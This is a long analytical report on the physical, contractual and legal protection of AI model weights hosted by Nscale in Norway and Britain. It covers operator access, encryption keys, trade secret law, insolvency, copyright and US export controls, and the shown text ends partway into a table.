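Customers of Nscale's British cloud can rent anything from whole servers to a managed service. They cannot change the firmware, the fast network between GPUs or the inner workings of the storage system, which Computacenter says Nscale alone operates. Nscale also supplies the virtualisation layer that separates customers on a shared server. Customers therefore must trust Nscale's staff not to read a running model's weights.

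Those staff include support teams based in Britain and people in the data centres. Nscale also has support agreements with equipment makers, whose engineers might help with repairs. Computacenter lists Developed Vetting, the top secret clearance, but does not say that every technician has it.

Customers can see records of Nscale's activity in real time, and Nscale keeps the records for at least a year. The records should show when an administrator opens a customer's storage with the normal tools, but are less likely to reveal the theft of a drive.

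Nscale says on its sub-processor page that data centre providers may have "controlled physical access" to equipment but no "routine logical access", meaning access by login, to customers' personal data. This matters for most of Nscale's current sites because, according to Deutscher, four of the five in operation are colocation buildings that it shares with other organisations. The word "routine" allows for exceptions, perhaps during an emergency repair.

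At Narvik, Nordscale Operations' staff will be in much the same position as a colocation company's staff. When Nscale announced the venture, it did not say whether Nordscale's staff would be able to log in to any systems.

### Who holds the keys, and to what?

Computacenter says that Nscale encrypts all its drives and encrypts each tenant's storage separately. Since Nscale runs the storage system, it probably holds the keys unless a customer arranges otherwise. This encryption protects a customer from burglars and other tenants, but not from Nscale.

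A customer could encrypt its weights before uploading them, but it would still need confidential computing to protect them while the model is running, and Computacenter does not include that among the service's features.

The listing mentions weights only once, where Computacenter includes "trained and fine-tuned model binaries and weights" among the things the service can back up. Customers choose what to copy and how often, and Nscale uses several data centres for disaster recovery, so a backup may put the weights in a second building. It might also put them in a second country, because Computacenter gives both Britain and the European Economic Area as storage locations, although it advertises "guaranteed UK data sovereignty". Customers can control the location, but one that wanted every copy in Britain would also have to check where its backups were stored.

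Computacenter says the service's cryptography is not secure against future quantum computers. This is probably a small risk for weights, which may well be obsolete before a thief has such a computer. The risk is greater for prompts containing secrets that must be kept for decades.

The rules on Nscale's sub-processor page would not normally cover weights, because they apply only to personal data in a customer's files. European data protection regulators concluded in December 2024 that some AI models can contain personal data from their training, so the rules could arguably cover those models' weights, but a developer worried about theft would be unlikely to want to rely on that argument.

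### What happens when an authority asks?

Under its acceptable use policy, Nscale may investigate suspected misuse, intercept traffic, remove or modify offending content, and pass user data to police or regulators. The policy does not require Nscale to tell the customer. A large customer would normally insist on such a requirement in its own contract. Microsoft's standard terms require it to tell its cloud customers about an authority's demand for their data unless the law forbids it.

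If a Norwegian authority ordered Nscale to hand over a server at Narvik that was running an OpenAI model for Microsoft, OpenAI might learn of the order late or not at all. Nscale would have to tell Microsoft only if their contract or the law required it, and Microsoft would have to tell OpenAI only if the law or its own contract with OpenAI required it.

Nscale may lack the technical means to exercise some of the rights it reserves. For example, it cannot usefully edit a file encrypted with the tenant's own key, though it can disconnect any server in its building.

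Nscale also forbids customers, including AI developers, to test its platform's defences for themselves without its written consent. Cloud companies commonly have this rule because one customer's test can disrupt the others. On the British cloud, an approved outside firm tests the defences at least once a year.

The policy has no clause on governing law. Nscale bans activity that is illegal under UK law and requires customers to obey British, American and European export controls, but neither rule determines which country's law would apply in a contract dispute. Nscale and Microsoft have not announced which law they chose for Narvik.

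### What can certificates and the prospectus establish?

Computacenter lists the British service's security governance as certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Nscale's job advertisement for a *Senior Information Security Manager* names several other compliance programmes, including SOC 2 Type II, but it is not evidence that Nscale has passed them.

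In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. Narvik has not opened, so nobody can have tested its controls in normal operation. Even passing the audit would not show who has the keys, because an operator that holds its tenants' keys can pass if it looks after them properly.

Nscale's prospectus is a better guide to its creditors than to its security controls, because companies write prospectuses for investors and usually describe cyber security as a risk to the whole business. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 to $5.5 billion at the end of September. Latham & Watkins describe the $790 million Narvik loan as "senior secured", which means that its lenders rank ahead of others and can claim specified property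 if the borrower defaults. The loan probably does not cover the GPUs, so the lenders' claim may be limited to the building and its equipment.

### What a private contract might contain

CoreWeave, an American neocloud, has filed versions of its customer contracts with the US securities regulator. These filings are the nearest public equivalent to Nscale's contract with Microsoft.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is subtitled "Bare Metal Environment", so OpenAI has agreed before to rent whole servers from a neocloud. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has separate exhibits for security standards and data protection. Nscale's contract with Microsoft probably has similar exhibits, since Microsoft is at least as demanding a customer.

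CoreWeave left parts of its OpenAI agreement out of the version it filed, on the grounds that they were confidential and not material to investors. If Nscale files its Microsoft contract, it may be able to withhold the terms on keys and access in the same way.

In another contract, CoreWeave promises to cover the customer's costs if a third party makes a claim against the customer over a security incident. A similar clause at Narvik could have quite different effects depending on the tenant. If OpenAI rented the servers and a thief copied its weights, the loss would be OpenAI's own, and the operator might owe nothing. If Microsoft rented them and OpenAI made a claim against Microsoft, OpenAI would be the third party, and the operator might have to pay. Nscale may or may not have accepted such a clause.

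Under OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, subcontractors may not move a customer's data out of the customer's systems without written approval, and they must keep proof of that approval. These rules apply to people who provide professional services, such as consultants. OpenAI would presumably write separate terms for a company that runs a data centre.

### Do Microsoft's European controls protect weights?

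Microsoft offers its European cloud customers three controls that bear on keys and administrators. It announced the first and third in June 2025.

- External key management. The customer's master keys stay in a hardware security module that belongs to the customer or to a company it trusts. Azure has to call on that module to unlock the customer's stored data.
- Customer Lockbox. If a Microsoft engineer needs to see a customer's content to fix a problem, the customer can approve or refuse the request. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies and for legal demands.
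- Data Guardian. Microsoft staff who live in Europe control remote access to the systems that hold European customers' data. They watch in real time if an engineer elsewhere needs to connect, and Microsoft keeps a log designed to reveal tampering.

Suppose a bank in Oslo stores loan files on Azure and uses an OpenAI model to summarise them. The bank can keep the master key to the stored files, use Customer Lockbox to refuse a Microsoft engineer's request to open them, and rely on European staff to supervise remote access. None of these controls gives the bank or OpenAI any say over the model's weights. Customer Lockbox requests go to the bank for approval, not to OpenAI, and Microsoft could not sensibly encrypt the model with one bank's key because many customers share the same copy.

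If the bank instead trains its own model and uploads it, the weights should get the same protection as the bank's loan files, because Microsoft's definition of customer data includes files and software that a customer provides through the service.

| Control | Customer's stored files | Weights the customer uploaded | OpenAI's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys held by the customer | Protected while stored | Protected while stored, if the storage service supports it | Not protected |
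| Customer approves engineers' access | Protected, with exceptions | Protected, with exceptions | Not protected |
| European staff supervise and log access | Protected against unsupervised remote access | The same | Perhaps protected, where the weights are on the same systems |

Customer Lockbox and Data Guardian apply to Microsoft's engineers. An Nscale technician replacing a drive at Narvik would not trigger a Lockbox request, and a Nordscale employee repairing a cooling pipe would not appear in a log of remote connections. Customer-held keys would still help if a drive were stolen, because it would hold only encrypted files.

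OpenAI may have comparable rights over its own weights, such as approving who can obtain the keys, under the unpublished parts of its licence to Microsoft.

### Who controls what at each site?

In the table, "stated" means a company has said so publicly. "Inferred" means the answer is based on the usual form of such contracts and could be wrong. The Loughton column shows the plan before Microsoft left, and the last column shows Stargate UK as OpenAI and its partners proposed it.

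| Layer | Narvik | Loughton | Stargate UK at Cobalt Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Stated: Nscale | Stated: Nscale | Unknown: Stellium owns DC1, but the partners named no building |
| Facility staff with physical access | Stated: Nordscale Operations and its contractors | Inferred: Nscale or its contractors | Inferred: the building's owner |
| Servers and firmware | Inferred: Nscale | Inferred: Nscale | Inferred: Nscale |
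| Cloud software | Inferred: Microsoft | Inferred: Microsoft | Unknown: OpenAI or Nscale |
| Keys to the weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Owner of the weights | Unknown: Microsoft has named no model | Unknown: Microsoft named no model | Stated: OpenAI |

The inference about Narvik's servers is the least certain. Nscale called the project "solely managed by Nscale", which suggests that its staff will maintain the machines. But Microsoft is renting tens of thousands of GPUs and may have insisted on approving firmware updates or installing them itself.

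### Why is so little public?

At Loughton and Stargate UK, the most likely reason is that the companies had not settled the details. No company has said that it installed any of the GPUs planned for either project, and OpenAI had only agreed to explore renting those planned for Stargate UK. Parts of the Narvik arrangement may also be undecided, since production is not due to start until 2027 and it is unclear whether the GB300 racks Microsoft ordered support confidential computing.

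Commercial secrecy is another ordinary explanation. If Nscale published the security terms Microsoft negotiated, its next large customer would ask for terms at least as strong. Customers also often require suppliers to keep contracts confidential.

There are security reasons to withhold some of these details. Knowing which employees can approve the release of a key, or where the key server is, would help an attacker. It is harder to see how knowing only which company holds the keys would help. AWS has publicly described how it keeps model developers out of the accounts that hold their models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a full design for protecting weights.

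Nscale may also be keeping quiet because the answers would embarrass it. It sells "sovereign" computing, and customers might think less of it if they learned that its administrators could read their models, or that an American company held every key. Nscale is also trying to sell shares, and the loss of Loughton alone could put its listing at risk, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Disclosing a weakness now could therefore be especially damaging. There is no evidence of such a weakness at Narvik.

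Another possible explanation is that few people have asked. Banks, hospitals and government departments want to know what happens to their records, and data protection law requires suppliers to answer. The developer has the most to lose if someone copies the weights, and it can ask its questions privately when it negotiates the contract.

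## What do British and Norwegian law say about weights held in someone else's building?

In both countries, a developer keeps its rights in a model when a copy is stored in another company's building, and neither the operator nor its lenders gain a right to use that copy. The developer's main protection is trade secret law, but the developer does not own the copy in the way that Nscale owns a server. It has good claims against anyone who misuses the weights, but less certain ways to get a particular drive wiped or returned.

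These are the default rules, and the private contracts at each site can add to them or change many of them.

### Who has rights in a copy?

A drive at Narvik might hold an OpenAI model that Microsoft runs under licence. The drive is a physical object and probably belongs to Nscale or to a company that finances its equipment. The weights on it are information, which English law has long refused to treat as property in itself. The table shows what each party would normally have.

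| Party | What it has rights in | Its right to use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The trade secret, and perhaps copyright | Full, subject to any licence it has granted |
| Cloud company | Its licence and its contract for the machines | As far as the licence allows |
| Operator | The servers and drives, if it owns them | None, unless a contract grants one |
| Landowner, if separate | The land and building | None |
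| Lender | Its claim on whatever property secures the loan | None |

Trade secret law fits model weights better than copyright, which is uncertain because no person wrote the numbers. HSF Kramer's *Trade secrets added protection in force* (2018) lists three conditions for protection under Britain's 2018 regulations: the information is secret, its secrecy makes it commercially valuable, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 should meet all three if the companies holding them take proper care. Open-weight models don't meet the first, because anyone can download their weights.

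The UK's *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018* define an infringer as someone who has unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret. The law firm Prettys explains that "unlawfully" refers to older case law on breach of confidence. Under that case law, someone who has no contract with the owner can still owe a duty of confidence if they know, or ought to know, that the information is confidential. This partly makes up for the lack of a contract between OpenAI and Nscale at Narvik. If an Nscale technician copied an OpenAI model and sold it, OpenAI could sue the technician, and also a buyer who realised what the file was. The court could order them to stop using the weights, destroy their copies and pay compensation. Such an order would do little against an anonymous thief abroad.

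Norway's trade secrets act, *forretningshemmelighetsloven*, has almost the same definition of a trade secret, because both countries based their rules on the same EU directive. Norway's parliament voted for the act in February 2020 (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 44 (2019–2020)*, 2020), and it came into force the following January. A parliamentary committee report lists three kinds of infringement: acquiring a secret, using it and passing it on. A Norwegian technician who copied the weights without permission could therefore infringe the act before running or selling them.

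The condition for protection most likely to cause trouble is that the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. According to GCE Ocean's *Ny lov om vern av forretningshemmeligheter*, a careless owner can lose protection in Norway. The Supreme Court had earlier accepted that a need for secrecy could be obvious from the situation, but lawmakers wanted owners to do more than rely on that, and called the change a "cautious tightening". What counts as reasonable depends on the business. If a developer stored weights worth billions unencrypted on an operator's drives, with no confidentiality terms in the chain of contracts, a thief's lawyers could argue that it had not taken reasonable steps. Security measures that a developer takes against the operator therefore also support its case in court.

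### Can an operator hold the weights until someone pays?

Under English law, a garage can usually keep a car until the owner pays for the repairs, a right called a possessory lien. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal decided that a company holding a customer's database had no such right over the database.

Datateam published magazines, and Your Response maintained its database of subscribers, sometimes making hundreds of changes a day. Datateam became unhappy with the service and tried to end the contract. Your Response then refused to release the database until Datateam paid its bills, while Datateam refused to pay until it had the database. Their agreement, partly written and partly oral, did not cover how Your Response would hand over the data when the contract ended.

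The first judge sided with Your Response, reasoning that electronic records were much like paper ones. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to CMS's *Tangible vs intangible*, Lord Justice Moore-Bick held that a lien requires possession, that only physical objects can be possessed, and that controlling a database is different from possessing it. He saw some benefit in extending the law to digital property but thought Parliament should decide. Lord Justice Davis worried that a new kind of lien would put some creditors ahead of others in insolvencies. Pinsent Masons reported at the time that Your Response had breached its contract by refusing to hand over a copy.

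If Microsoft fell behind on its rent at an English site, Nscale could not claim a lien over the weights on Nscale's servers. Nscale could probably still suspend the service if the contract allowed it, which would put more pressure on a tenant with customers waiting. The ruling did not change the law on liens over physical objects. If Nscale had put its own servers in Stellium's building at Cobalt Park and stopped paying, Stellium might have had a right to keep the servers, though for simple storage it would normally have needed a contract term granting that right.

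Unlike Datateam, which needed its database back, a model developer has other copies and mostly wants the one in the data centre destroyed. The 2014 ruling gives it no general right to enter the building and wipe another company's drives. Mondaq's *Do service providers have a lien over data* advises companies to settle in the contract what happens to data when the arrangement ends. It adds that a provider needs its customer's express agreement to have a right to withhold the customer's data, so a tenant should look for such a clause before signing.

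Norwegian law has a comparable right to hold physical things, called *tilbakeholdsrett*. It is less clear how a Norwegian court would treat a file, which is another reason to address this in the Narvik contract.

### Did the 2025 digital assets act make weights property?

The answer is probably no. Parliament did legislate eleven years after Moore-Bick's invitation, but mainly to benefit cryptocurrency owners. English law traditionally divides personal property into physical things and rights that a court can enforce, such as debts. Under the single operative clause of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. The act came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so it covers Loughton and Cobalt Park.

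The clause removes one obstacle but does not specify which digital things qualify as property. Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister who introduced the bill, told the House of Lords that pure information cannot be property because it "can be copied exactly without affecting the original version", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. His example was a Word document, which the sender still has after sending it to somebody else. The same is true of model weights.

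The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the act, calls a thing "rivalrous" if one person's use of it makes it less available to others. A bitcoin is rivalrous because its owner can spend it only once. According to Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*, the commission thought digital files would usually fail this test. Wiggin's *Let’s make it official* gives a file on a hard drive as an example of something non-rivalrous.

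The test concerns use of the model, and OpenAI could go on running its model exactly as before while a thief ran another copy. A stolen copy may still hurt the developer, since a secret model is worth more than one that competitors also have, but the test does not cover that loss of value.

*R v Andrew Lakeman*, a criminal case from January 2026, supports the same conclusion. A former employee of a video game company was accused of taking about 705 billion virtual "gold pieces" from players' accounts and selling them, and the Court of Appeal had to consider whether the gold was property that someone could steal. The court distinguished the gold, which a player controls and can transfer, from the computer data representing it. The judges wrote that the data was not rivalrous and that any value it had as data lay only in "such protection as is afforded by the law of intellectual property".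 The value of model weights is in the data itself, and there is no separate object like the gold for a court to treat as property.

According to the same judgment, it is widely accepted that confidential information cannot be stolen under the Theft Act. The rule comes from a 1979 case about a student who took an exam paper, read the questions and put it back. Someone who takes a drive from a data centre steals the drive, but copying the weights and leaving the drive in place is probably not theft. The person who copies them may well commit a computer misuse offence, though, and would face a claim for breach of confidence.

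The courts could still decide that some digital files qualify under the 2025 act, because Parliament deliberately left the question to them. Until a court does so, a developer would be unwise to rely on the act.

### What if Nscale became insolvent?

These distinctions could matter most if a company becomes insolvent, because its creditors are entitled only to what belongs to the company. There is no report that Nscale is insolvent, but its debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion on 30 September 2026, according to Dina. Nscale expected to report a loss of $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, and told investors that it "will require additional capital".

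Companies that build data centres usually borrow heavily before their customers start paying. By November, Nscale had $105.8 billion of signed contracts. Its debt may include the convertible financing of more than $3 billion that it agreed in September, which the lenders can exchange for shares. Delays like the one at Loughton could leave Nscale with loan payments due and too little income to cover them.

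Each of the group's many companies would have its own insolvency proceedings. The usual rescue procedure for an English company is administration, in which an insolvency practitioner takes over from the directors and creditors generally cannot seize property without permission. When a Norwegian company goes bankrupt, a court appoints a trustee, the *bostyrer*, who can choose whether to continue the company's contracts. If only the English parent failed, its administrator would control the shares in the Norwegian companies, and the Narvik site might keep operating as before.

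Public documents do not clearly show which property Nscale's secured lenders could claim. Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* shows that the company, then the group's parent, cleared three registered charges (lenders' claims on its property) on 29 October 2025. Charges over Narvik would normally be in Norwegian registers, under the Norwegian companies' names. Nscale (2026) named the banks behind the Narvik loan but did not describe their security.

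| Nscale's asset | What an administrator, trustee or secured lender could do | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Sell them, or find a new operator | New people control the doors |
| Servers and GPUs | Keep them running, or sell them | Drives may leave the site with copies on them |
| Contract with Microsoft | Collect the rent, or transfer the contract if its terms allow | A new company may become the operator |
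| Logins and storage keys | Use them to run the business | Someone new can give orders to the people who hold them |

The weights are not in the left-hand column because Nscale does not own them. A lender that took the servers, or a company that bought them at auction, would gain no right to run the models on their drives.

### What happens to encrypted weights on seized machines?

If a lender's contractors switched off a rack at Narvik and removed it for sale, the buyer could not read the weights stored on it, provided Microsoft had encrypted them and kept the key elsewhere.

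The result is different if Nscale has the key. A company's administrator can direct its staff and use its systems, including any key service it runs. The administrator would be an officer of the court, bound by trade secret law, with no wish to steal a model. But he would have little money, a duty to creditors and perhaps only a few weeks to find a buyer. Unpaid employees might leave, including the guards and the technicians who destroy failed drives. In an insolvency, the risk to the weights probably comes more from this sort of neglect than from any creditor's legal claim.

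### Which contract terms would help the tenant?

The most useful terms deal with the days after a default, when nobody may have time to negotiate:

- Nscale and its lenders acknowledge that they have no rights in the tenant's data and no lien over it.
- The tenant alone has the keys to the weights.
- Nobody may remove or sell a server until the tenant has wiped its drives or removed them, for a fixed price if necessary.
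- Nscale must warn the tenant promptly if it misses a loan payment.
- The tenant may pay for electricity, guards and maintenance itself, and deduct the cost from its rent.

A promise from Nscale alone would not bind the lenders, because they are not parties to its contract with Microsoft. Large tenants therefore often sign a separate agreement with the lenders, who agree to leave the tenant in place as long as it pays. Microsoft could use such an agreement to get the lenders to accept the rule about drives. OpenAI is one step further removed, so it would need Microsoft to ask for this.

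A right to leave also helps the tenant, but it does not protect the weights by itself, because Microsoft could stop paying for a failed site within days and still have thousands of drives inside it.

### Can a model be an infringing copy when it arrives in Britain?

People outside the chain of contracts may also bring claims over the weights if the developer used their work in training. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court considered whether bringing a model into Britain could infringe copyright even though the developer had trained it abroad.

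Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim of "secondary" infringement. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids anyone to import an article into Britain, or to possess or deal in it commercially, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

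In her judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a developer could not escape the rule on infringing copies by sending its weights over the internet instead of on a disk. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights had never stored any of Getty's pictures. Using copies during training did not change this, according to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*.

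The ruling protects an imported model only if, like Stable Diffusion, it does not store copies of the works it was trained on. Some language models can repeat passages of their training text almost word for word, so a claimant could argue that they store copies. A court in Munich accepted a similar argument a week after the ruling, in a case about song lyrics and OpenAI's models.

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy of anything (Tobitt, 2025). The judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the Court of Appeal hearing. The court appears not to have decided the appeal by early December 2026, so the High Court's ruling still stands.

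If Getty wins, the location of the weights will matter a great deal. A developer that serves British users from Norway sends them answers and imports no weights. One that runs the same model at Cobalt Park has to bring a copy into Britain, and might then have to defend its training methods under British law. The company that runs the model, and perhaps even the operator that owns the drives, could face a claim for possessing it once they had reason to believe that it infringed. (A court would first have to decide what it means to possess an intangible article, which sits awkwardly with the 2014 database ruling.)

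This gives some support to the complaint about copyright rules that OpenAI made when it paused Stargate UK. The test for imported articles is whether making them in Britain would have been unlawful. If Parliament allowed developers to train on copyrighted works, training in Britain would often be lawful, and importing the finished weights would be much safer even if Getty won. The government originally favoured such a change, but 88% of the more than 11,500 responses to its consultation favoured requiring licences, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*, and ministers retreated in March 2026. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes said they had left "everyone in limbo", according to Readit.

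Other companies hosted models in Britain despite the legal risk. While Getty's case was unresolved, Microsoft was running OpenAI models in Britain that June, and AWS was offering Claude Opus 5.5 from London in November. Copyright may have made Stargate UK less attractive, but it was probably not enough to stop the project.

### What must a Norwegian data centre operator do?

Norway regulates data centre operators directly. Under its new Electronic Communications Act, in force since 1 January 2025, operators above a small size must register with Nkom, the national communications authority. Existing operators had until July 2025 to register. Operators must also keep their services adequately secure, which involves assessing risks, controlling access and preparing for emergencies. Nkom can inspect them and order improvements.

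A separate Digital Security Act followed in October 2025. It requires providers of certain important services, including larger cloud companies, to manage their security risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

These duties should make a careless operator less likely at Narvik and give a regulator a reason to inspect the site, but they give a model's developer no rights. An operator could satisfy Nkom while holding its tenants' keys, and could report a break-in to the authorities without telling OpenAI. Nscale and Nordscale Operations, which will share the work at Narvik, will need to settle with Nkom which of them is the operator for each duty, preferably before the site opens.

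### Who has to obey a court order?

A court generally orders a document from whoever possesses or controls it, who may not be the owner. In English civil cases, a party must disclose relevant documents, including electronic files, that it physically has or has a right to obtain, inspect or copy. This is compatible with the 2014 database ruling, in which Moore-Bick thought it a "far cry" from disclosing electronic documents to possessing them like physical objects, as Mondaq's *Intangible property* reports. Norway's Dispute Act similarly requires people to produce evidence that they have or can obtain. Police in both countries can seize physical evidence.

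Imagine that a publisher sues over an OpenAI model running at Narvik and asks the court to let its experts examine the weights.

| Company | What it has | What it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nordscale Operations | Access to the building | Probably only entry to the site and its visitor records |
| Nscale | The servers and drives | The drives, which may be unreadable; readable weights if it has the keys or can log in |
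| Microsoft | Administrator access and probably the keys | A usable copy |
| OpenAI | Its own copies, and perhaps a contractual right to Microsoft's | A usable copy, from wherever it keeps one |

The publisher would get more from an order against Microsoft or OpenAI than from one against Nscale. An order against Nscale would be easier to enforce, since the company has property and staff in Norway, but it might yield only encrypted drives if Nscale had never held the key. This is another advantage for a tenant of keeping its own keys, because anyone who wants readable weights has to approach the tenant or the developer, who can object.

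A judge could refuse an order as too broad, or allow only named experts to examine the model on a secure computer under a duty of confidence. The EU directive behind both countries' trade secret rules requires courts to protect secrets during litigation, and CMS's *Case law on Trade Secrets in Norway* calls one method a "confidentiality club". Norwegian courts can also excuse a witness from revealing business secrets. A judge would probably ask first whether the publisher needed the weights, because the publisher could test many of its claims by prompting the model.

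Britain and Norway also have surveillance, intelligence and emergency powers that operate separately from these ordinary court procedures. The Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (2018) contains some of Norway's powers.

OpenAI can ask a court to protect its secrets only if it learns of an order against Nscale in time. Contracts that require Nscale to notify Microsoft of such an order, and Microsoft to notify OpenAI, would make timely notice more likely.

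## Does the United States restrict sending model weights to Britain and Norway?

Developers can normally send model weights to Britain or Norway without asking the US government's permission, because American export law has had no licence requirement specific to model weights since 19 November 2026. Companies can usually send the GPUs without a licence too, unless the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms. But the US government can still stop a particular model at short notice, as it did in June 2026.

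### How can a file be an export?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the regulations and keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a control number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's number, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most items not on the list need a licence only for an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a prohibited use such as weapons development.

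Four legal terms matter for weights:

- An export is any sending of an item out of the United States. Uploading a file to a server in Narvik counts as much as posting a drive there.
- A re-export is a movement from one foreign country to another, for example from Narvik to Sines in Portugal.
- An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country.
- A release happens when a foreign person actually learns controlled technology, for example by reading it. If a Swedish engineer reads it in Texas, the law treats that as an export to Sweden. If she reads it in Norway, it is a re-export to Sweden.

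Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption that meets a US government standard or is equally effective. The data must stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. The company also may not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo. If the company hands over the key knowing that this will release the technology to somebody, it needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself.

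The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's position on remote access to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS has also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. On that reading, a customer in Oslo can use a model in Texas without anyone exporting the weights.

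### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration placed export controls on model weights for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created control number 4E091 for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence or a licence exception to send such weights anywhere in the world.

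BIS named 18 foreign countries and territories as low-risk, including Britain and Norway. The other European countries on the list were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Portugal was not on it, which would have affected the GPUs at Sines.

Companies from the low-risk group could receive weights under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the conditions. The receiving company, or its ultimate parent, had to have its headquarters in the United States or a low-risk country. The company could be located almost anywhere except Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs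 of the security guidelines BIS had written for large approved data centres. Companies had until January 2026 to meet those paragraphs.

Developers who used the exception to send weights did not have to file anything with BIS, because its certification and reporting requirements applied to chips. BIS could therefore have received a certificate for the GPUs at Narvik without learning whose models were on them.

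The rule did not restrict most use of AI. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet, and developers could publish open weights freely. But it warned cloud companies to be careful when helping firms from outside the low-risk group train a model above the threshold. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, they should ask whether the customer meant to export the finished weights.

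### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The Commerce Department promised a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

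4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, because a press release does not repeal a regulation. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally removed the rule. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrawn it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

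Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the 2025 announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the planned repeal was not yet final enough to review, but that the instruction not to enforce did count as a rule. During the delay, a developer could send weights to Norway with little fear of prosecution, but only because officials had chosen not to enforce a regulation that was still formally in force.

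### What is in force in December 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal includes 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS did not replace that control with another.

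The new rule took effect on publication, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. (Anyone looking it up should search for "super intelligence", the term BIS now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.) Its main provisions concern chips:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
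- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- The licence requirement for advanced chips going anywhere in the world has gone. Older requirements for a list of higher-risk countries are back in force.

A separate January 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau. Among other conditions, total shipments of a product to those two markets may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

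BIS is now trying to limit who can use the machines, including remotely, and none of these provisions controls copies of a model. In 2025, BIS was also trying to limit where finished models were stored.

The government can still restrict an individual model. Under the EAR, BIS can notify a company individually that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came while 4E091 was in the regulations but unenforced. It covered using the models as well as holding copies of them, which went beyond what BIS usually treats as an export. It also interrupted the service from Stockholm, although Sweden had been on the 2025 low-risk list. The absence of a general rule therefore does not guarantee that a developer with weights in Narvik will remain free of restrictions.

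### One copy, sent to Narvik

Suppose an American developer rents servers at Narvik for a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer encrypts the weights in Texas, sends them to Norway and keeps the key until an approved server requests it. A Norwegian employee of Nscale has administrator access to the machines. The table assumes that the encryption meets BIS's conditions.

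| What happens | Is it an export? | Licence under the 2025 rule | Licence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
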